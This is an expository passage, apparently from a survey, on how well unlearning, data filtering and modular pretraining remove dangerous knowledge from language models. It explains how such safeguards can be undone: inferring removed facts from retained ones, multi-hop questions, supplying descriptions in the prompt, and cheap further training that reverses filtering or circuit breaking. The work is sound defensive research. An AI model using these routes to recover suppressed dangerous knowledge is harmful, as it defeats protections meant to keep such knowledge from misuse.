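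An uplift of zero is not good news for safety, because here it means that the user no longer needs the guarded model and its safeguards protect against less. At any time, the gain from combining a guarded model's answers comes mostly from tasks that it can do and the best free model can't. The range of such tasks is fairly narrow. According to the research group Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

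The band would still exist even if the free models fully caught up. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider may run the same model faster than a user could at home, say at 100 tokens per second instead of one, or connect it to better tools. The users who gain most would then be those who lack computing power, regardless of what they already know.

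## Unlearning a fact that other facts imply

Unlearning changes the model itself, so in principle it could remove enough of the permitted facts that users can no longer combine them to rebuild a forbidden one. The difficulty is choosing which facts to remove, because a method that deletes only the forbidden fact leaves in place the facts that imply it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that loses the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, users can still infer that it is a volcano.

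### Facts, rules and what follows from them

The researchers who introduced deep unlearning in 2024 chose a setting simple enough for exact definitions. A fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt). K is the set of facts that the model holds, and R is a set of rules such as

if A's husband is B, and B's child is C, then A's child is C

The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), is Spera's closure applied to the facts in one model: K and everything that follows from it.

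Suppose K contains three facts:

- Camila's child is Wyatt.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Xavier's child is Wyatt.

If the developer wants to remove the fact about Camila's child, deleting it alone achieves nothing, because the rule restores it from the other two. A set of facts U is a deep unlearning set for a target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that k no longer follows from what remains after U is gone. The set is minimal if putting back any one of its facts would make the target deducible again. There are two minimal sets here. One contains the target and Camila's marriage, and the other contains the target and the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt. Deleting all three facts would also work, but it would waste one.

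The two minimal sets are equally good by this definition, but they may not be for a developer who needs the model to answer questions about marriages. With either set, the model must unlearn a permitted fact. If a forbidden fact lies in the closure of the permitted facts, no unlearning method can keep all the permitted facts and also make the forbidden one impossible to deduce.

Two measures describe how well a method does. If D is the set of facts that the method actually removed, then

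recall = the largest value of |D ∩ M| / |M| over all minimal sets M

Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model still gets right. In the example, a method that deletes only the target has a recall of 1/2.

Recall can be high even when the target can still be deduced. Suppose the model also holds the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and another rule implies from this that Xavier's child is Wyatt. The minimal set that leaves out Camila's marriage now contains three facts: the target, Xavier's child and Wyatt's father. A method that removes only the first two has a recall of 0.67, but the target can still be deduced in two steps. Any recall below 1 leaves the target deducible, because a removal that blocks every deduction always includes some minimal set in full. The researchers therefore also count outright successes.

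### A test with one fact at a time

To test existing methods, the researchers invented 100 people connected by 400 family facts, with another 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deducing facts from other facts. They fine-tuned four open models (GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) until the models memorised the facts, then tried to make them unlearn 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

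They compared four methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the parameters to make the target less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the half of DPO that concerns the rejected answer:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log N)

As in DPO, N is the answer's current probability divided by its original one. When N is 1, NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. They weaken as N approaches zero, whereas gradient ascent's updates don't and can ruin the model. The remaining two methods, task vectors and "Who's Harry Potter", start by overtraining a copy of the model on the target. Task vectors then subtract the resulting change from the original parameters, while "Who's Harry Potter" lowers the probabilities of the words the copy favours.

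Removing the target alone was easy, and gradient ascent did it with no significant loss of other facts. Deep unlearning was much harder, and no method reached a recall of 0.8 on any of the models while keeping at least 80% of the facts that didn't need to be removed. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, keeping 77% on average once recall had passed 0.8. When it had to keep 80%, its average recall was 0.75, so a target could typically still be deduced.

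That is a lot of damage for removing a single fact, and it was greatest among facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. For a dual-use subject, legitimate users are likely to ask about such closely related facts.

However, each method received only the target fact, and its loss included nothing about Camila's husband. It could remove supporting facts only by accident, although deep unlearning of one fact could require removing more than ten. The test therefore shows that these methods don't find the right facts to remove, but not how well they would work if someone identified those facts.

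### Clues that fall short of proof

The rule about husbands and children always holds in the invented families, but in a real family Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. In most real knowledge, facts make other facts likely without implying them. Wei and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the chief executive, so a fixed list of rules would miss the connection.

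Weak clues can add up. Suppose someone thinks it 10% likely that a person runs a company, and each of three clues is four times as likely to appear if that is true. One clue raises the probability to 31%, and all three raise it to 88% if they are independent. A developer who checked only for strict implications would miss this.

Wei and colleagues therefore attach a confidence to each fact. They ask the model whether a fact is true, offer the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and calculate the entropy of the three probabilities:

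H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.57 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. A fact counts as known if the model's answer is "Yes" and H is at most 1. The procedure starts from the target's subject and collects known facts that lead towards its object in at most three steps, taking candidates from a public database. A stronger language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rates how well the collected facts support the target, from 0 to 5. If the rating falls from 4 to 1 after unlearning, the forgetting score is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75.

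They tested five unlearning methods on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 200 real-world facts for each model. In most settings, the forgetting score was at least 20% lower when the judge was given the related facts than when it was given only the target and the model's confidence in it. Among the results that preserved most neighbouring knowledge, one of the better scores fell from 0.70 to 0.53. The gap was small mainly where a method had also destroyed much of the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. For example, one method still scored 0.90 with the related facts included, but the model gave its original answer to only 17.5% of questions about neighbouring facts.

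Some of the inferences that the judge accepted are loose. In one case, the model no longer confidently output that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still output that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. That makes B+H a good guess for the architect, but a company can own buildings by many architects. The judge also receives the target fact, so its rating reflects how easily someone who already suspects the fact could confirm it, and finding the fact without that hint would be harder.

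Still, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. When the judge rated a target higher than the students did, the target often had 50 to 100 supporting facts, and the students had trouble finding every route through them.

### Cutting the cheapest set of facts

The natural next step is to find the supporting facts and unlearn them along with the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), which works with existing unlearning methods.

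The procedure begins with a search that prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, notes every person or thing in the answer, and repeats the process for each one until it reaches the target's object or a maximum depth. It also reads the model's intermediate activations with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates them into words, because they sometimes point to a relevant name that the answer leaves out. The model must then confirm that a relation connects each pair of names.

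Many of the resulting paths don't support the target fact, because two people can be connected in ways that are irrelevant to it. A language model therefore checks whether the facts on each path together support the target fact. The procedure also discards paths containing a fact that the model being changed can't identify in a multiple-choice question.

Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to remove. It gives each fact t a cost u(t), equal to the model's confidence in it, and looks for the set C that minimises

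Σ u(t) over all t in C

while containing at least one fact from every path. Computer scientists call this a minimum cut. Suppose the search finds three paths from Camila to Wyatt, with these invented confidences:

- Camila's husband is Xavier (0.9), and Xavier's child is Wyatt (0.8).
- Camila's daughter is Ana (0.9), and Ana's brother is Wyatt (0.6).
- Camila's daughter is Ana (0.9), Ana's father is Xavier (0.7), and Xavier's child is Wyatt (0.8).

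Removing "Xavier's child is Wyatt" and "Ana's brother is Wyatt" breaks all three paths, with a penalty of 1.4. Removing the facts that name Camila's husband and daughter would also break them, but with a penalty of 1.8. DUMIC removes the pair with the lower penalty, and the model keeps the other three supporting facts.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter novels, which are full of family relationships and which many models have learned something about. For example, a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that Arthur is the father of both. The researchers extracted 4,122 relations from the seven books. For each model, they targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting paths among those it had learned.

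The forgetting score in this test measures how far the supporting paths have weakened. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in its weakest fact. Local knowledge is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers as it did before. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, and reasoning is the score on a set of 27 difficult tasks. These are the results for gradient ascent on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google:

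| Facts to unlearn | Forgetting | Local knowledge | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.738 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.756 | 0.698 |

The perfect forgetting score is misleading because a model that answered "Unknown" to everything, or produced only gibberish, would also break every path and lose all its local knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the model lost the target knowledge or its ability to write coherent text. The reasoning score of zero suggests a general collapse after a single pass through the 639 training examples. The model's MMLU score barely fell, probably because that test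 compared the probabilities of given answers instead of requiring the model to write its own.

The cut needed only 232 examples and avoided the collapse. It also left much of the supporting knowledge in place, and the reasoning score still fell by more than a tenth from its original level. The tradeoff was different on Qwen3.5-27B, another open model. Gradient ascent with the cut scored 0.926 on forgetting, compared with 0.799 for the targets alone, but local knowledge fell from 0.885 to 0.745, not much better than the 0.707 that remained after removing all the supporting facts.

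Part of the improvement on Qwen came from more training. When Wang and colleagues gave the targets-only version as many training examples as the cut had, its forgetting score rose from 0.799 to 0.871, more than halfway to 0.926. The cut still scored 0.033 to 0.167 higher with all five unlearning methods, so choosing the right facts does help, but less than it appeared to in the first comparison.

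### The paths that nobody found

A forgetting score of 0.926 is an average over paths, so it doesn't mean that 93% of the targets are safe. A target with ten paths can score 0.9 when nine are broken and one is intact. That one path is enough to rebuild the fact, so the developer has to break every path.

This makes the search the weak point of the procedure. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as the 2,794 in the researchers' own map of the novels, and it found none for 7% of the targets. It did better on Qwen, with 2,618 paths compared with 3,197. Without the Jacobian lens, it would have found only 828 paths on Gemma and 2,218 on Qwen, so quite a few of the connections don't show up in the models' ordinary answers. Even if the search finds each path with an independent probability of 90%, it will find all ten paths to a target only 35% of the time.

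A cut can also leave in place a fact that implies one it removed. In the example with Ana, the cut deletes "Xavier's child is Wyatt". If the search didn't treat "Wyatt's father is Xavier" as part of a path, and the model can still state it, then the deleted fact follows from it and can again be used to infer who Camila's child is.

The problem grew with the number of targets. On Qwen, the forgetting score averaged over the five methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. One method fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have covered the additional targets less well, leaving more paths uncut. They had ranked the targets by number of known paths, so the later ones had fewer and might have been expected to be easier to forget. The study doesn't separate missed paths from other possible causes, such as the difficulty of changing more facts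 at once. Two hundred facts from a series of novels is also a very small set compared with a scientific field.

### Questions that take several steps

Another way to test unlearning is to ask multi-hop questions, which depend on the removed fact without stating it. If a model has lost the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt, it should do poorly when asked where Camila's child was born, even if it still has Wyatt's birthplace. The earlier tests check whether other facts lead to the removed one, while multi-hop questions use the removed fact as a step toward another answer.

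Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, provided early evidence that models often pass the direct test but fail the multi-hop test. They used NPO to remove facts from Llama 3.1 8B and also trained it on facts to keep, because the model collapsed without that training. After unlearning, the share of direct questions about the removed facts for which they could extract the right answer fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. For multi-hop questions that relied on those facts, it fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. It also fell from 98.3% to 95.4% for multi-hop questions about facts the model was supposed to keep, so only part of the multi-hop drop was specific to the removed facts.

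A correct answer to a multi-hop question doesn't prove that the model still has the fact that unlearning was meant to remove, because the model may have learned the final answer directly or guessed it. Either way, the method failed to stop the information from coming out.

Choi and colleagues' remedy, MUNCH, breaks a question into smaller ones and declines to answer if the unlearned model is very uncertain about any of them. The smaller questions first go to the original model, which still has all the removed facts, so MUNCH works more like a filter than like unlearning. The paper also raises the question of how much connected knowledge should be removed, which no benchmark can settle. For example, removing knowledge of Camila's child need not mean removing knowledge of the town where he was born.

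The newest of these tests varies the kind of reasoning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that earlier benchmarks mostly used simple chains of facts. They added five other forms: applying a general rule to a case, moving from one name for something to another, finding what two things share, eliminating alternatives, and rejecting a claim because its consequence is false. For example, someone who learns that an enclosure holds either a lion or a tiger, and that it doesn't hold a lion, can conclude by elimination that it holds a tiger.

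They applied six unlearning methods to three open models and measured

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A method that did well on one form of question often did badly on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent had a forget quality of 72% on direct questions but 33% on elimination. Task vectors scored 63.5% on chains and 27.6% on backward reasoning. Some scores were negative, meaning the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning. The hardest form depended on the method, so there was no single weak form for a developer to fix.

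Qian and colleagues then applied three known techniques for bringing back unlearned knowledge, none of which gives the model new information. They measured how often each technique recovered answers to questions the model had stopped answering. The recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and recovery technique, although many of the differences were small. In one of the clearer cases, on Qwen3-32B, the rate was 47% for multi-hop questions and 30% for direct ones.

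The most likely explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses a fact when the question is asked in the usual way, and leaves its connections to other facts intact. Guessing may also contribute, because some of the multi-hop questions ask for a continent where the direct question asks for a country, and there are far fewer continents than countries.

Other benchmarks instead check whether unlearning removes too much. Qian and colleagues describe FaithUn as having 4,671 questions about unrelated facts that share an answer with a removed fact. A method that only taught the model never to say "Wyatt" would fail these.

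Models that write out their reasoning can reconstruct a removed fact there, even if they leave it out of the final answer. *REDaCT* (2026), a method for such models, therefore aims to remove the influence of the unwanted data from both the written reasoning and the answer.

### From family trees to skills and science

Family trees and novels are convenient for research because people can list the facts and identify which ones imply others. Qian and colleagues limit their conclusions to explicit facts. A developer who wants to suppress a dangerous skill or part of a science has no comparable list of facts and implications, and has reason to expect a harder task.

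One is that scientific laws are far more productive than rules about relatives. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that a year on Mars lasts 687 days. Kepler's third law says that a planet's year, measured in Earth years, is

T = a^1.5

where a is its average distance from the Sun as a multiple of the Earth's. For Mars, a is 1.524, so T is 1.88 years, or 687 days. To block this deduction, the developer has to remove either the distance or the law. The same law gives the year of every other planet, so removing it would cost astronomy students a great deal. Removing the distance may not be enough either, because they could calculate it from other measurements. In the family test, a deep unlearning set contains only facts and the rules always stay. In science, the rules are among the things that a model learns, and they are often the most useful.

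Skills are even harder to describe as paths between facts. Removing the parts a model needs to write a sorting program would also damage its ability to write almost any other program, since they share those parts. There are also many ways to sort a list, so blocking one well-known algorithm leaves the others available.

DUMIC's measure of cost doesn't capture this. It assigns a higher cost to facts that the model is confident about, but confidence is a poor indicator of how useful a fact is. A model might be unsure of something that thousands of chemists need and certain of the name of a minor character in a novel. For dual-use knowledge, the cost would have to reflect legitimate use, which is much harder to measure. *DUET* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, lists the boundary between what to forget and what to retain as a significant challenge.

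But scientific procedures may be harder to rebuild than family relationships in one way, because they can take many more steps. A family relationship usually takes two or three easy steps to deduce, and Wei and colleagues limited their search to three. A complicated procedure may take dozens. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and can't detect its mistakes, it completes the whole sequence correctly only 36% of the time. Removing a few crucial facts could therefore make a concept much harder to rebuild, even if it could still be deduced in principle. This protection shrinks as models get better at reasoning and checking their work, and none of these studies measured it for a real skill. They also used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest models could fill such gaps.

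Deep unlearning looks most promising for isolated facts that few other facts imply, such as a private person's address. A developer can search for those other facts fairly thoroughly, and few people will miss them. It is least promising for knowledge that follows from widely taught principles, because even the smallest set of facts a developer could remove may include standard textbook material. In both cases, the definition of deep unlearning considers only what follows from the facts the model retains, so it doesn't account for a user supplying a missing fact in the prompt.

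## Removing the knowledge when the user can supply it again

Even if a developer removed every fact that implies a forbidden one, users who know some of the missing facts could still type them into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for when a user teaches the model, through the prompt, something that the developer removed or that the model never learned.

### The argument in steps

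Language models can do a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model that has never seen a particular card game can often play a sensible hand after reading the rules.

Shumailov and colleagues combine this ability with the parts that the developer keeps. If the developer has removed the concept of a tiger, a user can state that some made-up word means a big striped cat and ask about the animal under that name. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after the removal, x a question about the concept and d the description. The claim is that

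M′(d + x) ≈ M(x)

A better method of removal wouldn't help, because no method can remove the material more thoroughly than exact unlearning does. If a model that was never trained on material about tigers can use a user's description of one, so can a model whose developer removed that material less completely.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who remove knowledge from a model must also keep filtering out attempts to bring it back for as long as the model is in use. They argue from examples and report no experiment, so they don't show how close the two sides of the formula are in practice.

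### How much the user has to describe

In the toy world, a tiger is just a big striped cat, so the description restores the whole concept. Real tigers also swim well and mostly live alone. Neither fact follows from "big striped cat", since many house cats avoid water and lions live in groups. A model that had lost all knowledge of tigers could work out from the description that the animal eats meat, but it might well get the swimming wrong. A description restores only what follows from it and from what the model still knows, and the user has to supply everything else. Shumailov and colleagues accept that some tasks can't be solved perfectly from a description alone.

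Some concepts also need longer descriptions than others. Three features are enough to describe the tiger, but a language has thousands of words whose meanings can't be worked out from anything else. Someone who wanted a model that doesn't know Spanish to translate a Spanish novel would have to supply something close to a dictionary and a grammar. A long prompt can hold both, but the user has to find them first.

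If the removal was incomplete, a much shorter hint may be enough. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) evaluates methods for erasing concepts from image generators, partly by testing whether an erased concept returns when the request names only something related to it. In its example, after a method called Semi-Permeable Membrane was used to remove Van Gogh's style, a request for a painting of a starry night still produced a picture in that style. The paper describes the same problem for specific concepts in general, including objects, celebrities and copyrighted characters.

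Earlier evaluations tended to miss this because they judged pictures of related concepts against the original model's pictures. They would count a starry night in Van Gogh's style as a related concept that the erasure had rightly preserved.

One picture can't show how often this happens. It also differs somewhat from the case Shumailov and colleagues describe, because the request didn't mention swirling brushwork or thick paint. The altered model had evidently kept the style and its link to the subject. A generator that had never trained on Van Gogh's work would need a description of the style, and would probably produce a poorer imitation. The developer's aim may also be contradictory here, because *The Starry Night* is a Van Gogh, and no model can reproduce it faithfully without his style.

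### Who holds the knowledge then

Suppose a developer forbids merge sort, a textbook method that sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. The model never trains on it, but it can still split lists, compare numbers and write programs.

A user who pastes in the complete method learns nothing about merge sort from the model, though the model may translate the method into another programming language. A user who remembers only the sentence above gets more from the model, which can turn that sentence into a working program and estimate how fast it runs. A user who has never heard of merge sort can't describe it and depends on the model to come up with the idea.

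The model therefore adds least for users who supply the most knowledge. Reintroducing removed knowledge matters mainly when a short, widely known description lets the model do a lot of work that users couldn't do themselves. A model with a search tool can also look up the description, even if the user doesn't know it and the model's parameters don't contain it.

This makes responsibility hard to assign. Shumailov and colleagues ask who should answer for it when a small, harmless piece of information from a user leads the model to a forbidden conclusion. They compare the question to old disputes about whether to blame the person who carries out an act, the person who orders it, or the maker or designer of the tool. They don't answer it, but they infer that unlearning can't be the only way to enforce a content policy when several parties can supply knowledge.

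### Leaving the material out from the start

Data filtering is the strongest form of removal, because a perfect filter would produce a model that had never been trained on the unwanted material, which is the goal of exact unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how close a practical filter comes to this, using the kind of biology covered by the WMDP benchmark as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

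Their filter has two stages, so the slower check runs on only a small share of documents. The first stage looks for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of those in the main part of training, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and discards those it classifies as being about the unwanted subject. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

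O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and another on data without any of the documents that the blocklist caught. For a third, they added the classifier in the last part of training to keep some of those documents, which reduced the share removed in that part from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. But always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. The first keeps only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them.

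The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models were fairly weak and had not been trained as chatbots, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge of facts more than the ability to use them.

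Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers trained the models further on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia articles, which left the filtered models as ignorant of the subject as before.

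Three hundred million tokens is still only about one for every 1,800 used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of further training could almost certainly run thousands. They think getting suitable text would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model learns a scientific fact from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in its knowledge. Rudeness doesn't depend on particular documents, and other researchers have found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out are sometimes easier to prompt into producing it.

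### The same questions with the book open

*Deep Ignorance* also reports an experiment on reintroduction, which the argument had lacked. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Models took the test twice, once with the question alone and once with the abstract in the prompt.

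When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. The filtered models could use information about the subject even though they had never learned it. Models with circuit breaking often failed to pick the right answer even though it was in the prompt.

This confirms a modest version of the argument. Each abstract contained the answer, so the models could read it without rebuilding anything from parts. The result doesn't show that a filtered model could use general knowledge to fill the gaps in a rough description and perform as well as a model trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the right abstract with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model probably adds little. It would add more if the answer were scattered across hundreds of papers that the user couldn't follow.

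Filtering and circuit breaking partly cover each other's weaknesses, because filtering withstands further training and circuit breaking withstands information in the prompt. No defence or combination of defences withstood both attacks at once. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to let users retrain it, and then has to defend mainly against information in the prompt.

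### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, and a harmless text can contain a little forbidden material. The developers of GPT-2 found in 2019 that it had learned basic French from English web pages containing occasional French sentences. Removing every such page would also have removed a lot of good English text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data token by token. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. A classifier labels each token using the words on both sides, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The stricter version, called removal, also replaces them with a blank marker.

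Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by how much computation the filtering wasted. If a filtered model trained with computation C predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with only C₀, then

slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

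Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a slowdown of 7,000 is a less drastic change in the model's predictions than it sounds. If, for example, loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computation, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher. The exam scores are better evidence that the filtered models were useless at medicine, though even the unfiltered models were small and not very good at it.

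Filtering also withstood retraining better than unlearning did. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models further on medical text until they caught up with the unfiltered model. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

Rathi and Radford found that refusal training on medical questions worked better when token removal had limited the model's medical knowledge. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused ordinary requests no more often. Refusal training worked poorly on the document-filtered model, which refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

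Their explanation is that the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The results support this, since filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. If they are right, the method may have a weakness that the study didn't test. A description made of everyday words contains nothing unfamiliar, so a request for "the big striped cat" might not trigger a refusal that the word "tiger" would.

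### Keeping the knowledge in a part that comes out

Filters depend on accurate labels, which are expensive. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Their method trains the model on all the data and confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of parameters. Text labeled as unwanted can change only those parameters, and the developer sets them to zero after training.

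The method still works well when some labels are missing. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish afterwards. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, probably because the labelled examples had already established where the model stored Spanish.

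Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to recover, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A strict data filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, also took 350 steps to undo. The new method kept more of these subjects than the filter did, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

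In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each sensitive subject and train it mainly on that subject's text. The provider can then switch each module on or off, so one model can replace several filtered ones, at a fifth of the training cost in their test with five combinations of subjects. For models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of data filtering. A blog post with the same title describes the research as preliminary and adds that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

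One of the smaller experiments shows how much a model can learn about a missing subject from permitted text. The researchers measured this with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needs to predict the subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is missing. The experiment used a collection of children's stories on 48 topics. For stories about a deadline, the ratio was still 0.65 when a filter had removed all of them, and 0.61 when the researchers switched off the module for that topic.

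The model had evidently learned from the other stories most of what it needed to predict a story about a deadline. This is an extreme case, since simple stories share their vocabulary and plots, whereas medicine has thousands of terms of its own. But it shows why even perfect filtering of a topic may remove much less knowledge than the developer hopes. Users can also still supply the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is, and recommend using it as one of several defences.

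### A test on protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them as open-weight models, and some filter viral proteins from the pretraining data as a precaution. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

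They compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones. For other proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore removed most of the benefit of a larger model for viral proteins, with no visible loss for other proteins. However, much of the effect came from a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection against others.

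Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, if suitable text were available.

Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more resources and a larger share of the original training data as models grew. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with model size. The study designs may explain part of the disagreement, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither study tested models close in size to the largest ones, for which it matters a good deal which trend holds.

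It is somewhat encouraging that, as the models recovered, they became good at a family of viral proteins mainly by training on that family and didn't readily generalise from others. However, further training on permitted data restored part of their lost ability to predict mutations. This kind of knowledge is harder to rebuild from permitted parts than the concept of a tiger. Controlling access to the missing data could therefore work as a safeguard, but most of these sequences are already public. The study didn't test information supplied in the prompt, which could weaken filtering for protein models that look up related sequences as they work.

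### What the law can expect from removal

Lawmakers and courts tend to treat data as either deleted or not. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and much of the early research on unlearning tried to apply that right to trained models. According to Bogen and colleagues, whether, and how far, the right extends to models is unsettled. It would be extreme to read the right as requiring an entire model to be deleted because one person objects, since the model also learned from thousands of other people.

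Bogen and colleagues' main criticism is that a developer can remove only definite pieces of data, but often wants to remove an idea. To remove Spiderman, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him and retrain, but photographs of children in Spiderman costumes would remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would also remove much that nobody wanted to remove. Researchers commonly call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining acts only on what is directly visible in the training data, so the unwanted information may still be latent in the new model or appear in its outputs. Someone also has to decide which data to leave out, and that choice can be arbitrary.

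Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish removing data from controlling abilities. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because a person's records are specific and identifiable. Even for privacy, current tests can only estimate the probability that the information is gone, while legally it is treated as either gone or not. They are more pessimistic about dangerous abilities, partly because a model that has lost one method may reach the same result by another. They also warn that unlearning can interfere with other safeguards, and that applying several safety measures to one model can markedly reduce its quality.

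Neither group rejects removal altogether. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it will ever achieve full compliance with the law, and want judges and policymakers to assess whether developers made reasonable efforts, and to expect imperfect results. Barez and colleagues want removal to be one part of a broader system. Later filtering experiments support both positions. Filtering withstood further training much better than the older unlearning methods did, but it didn't stop models from using the removed information when an abstract in the prompt supplied it.

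### Raising the cost for those who lack the missing piece

Shumailov and colleagues show that removing knowledge from a model can't guarantee that the model won't be misused, but a developer may be content to make misuse harder. Removal doesn't hinder a user who can describe the missing concept. Other users have to find a description elsewhere, recognise that it is the right one and notice any errors in it. If one in ten of the people who want merge sort can describe it, removal hinders the other nine, unless the model can work out the method without a description.

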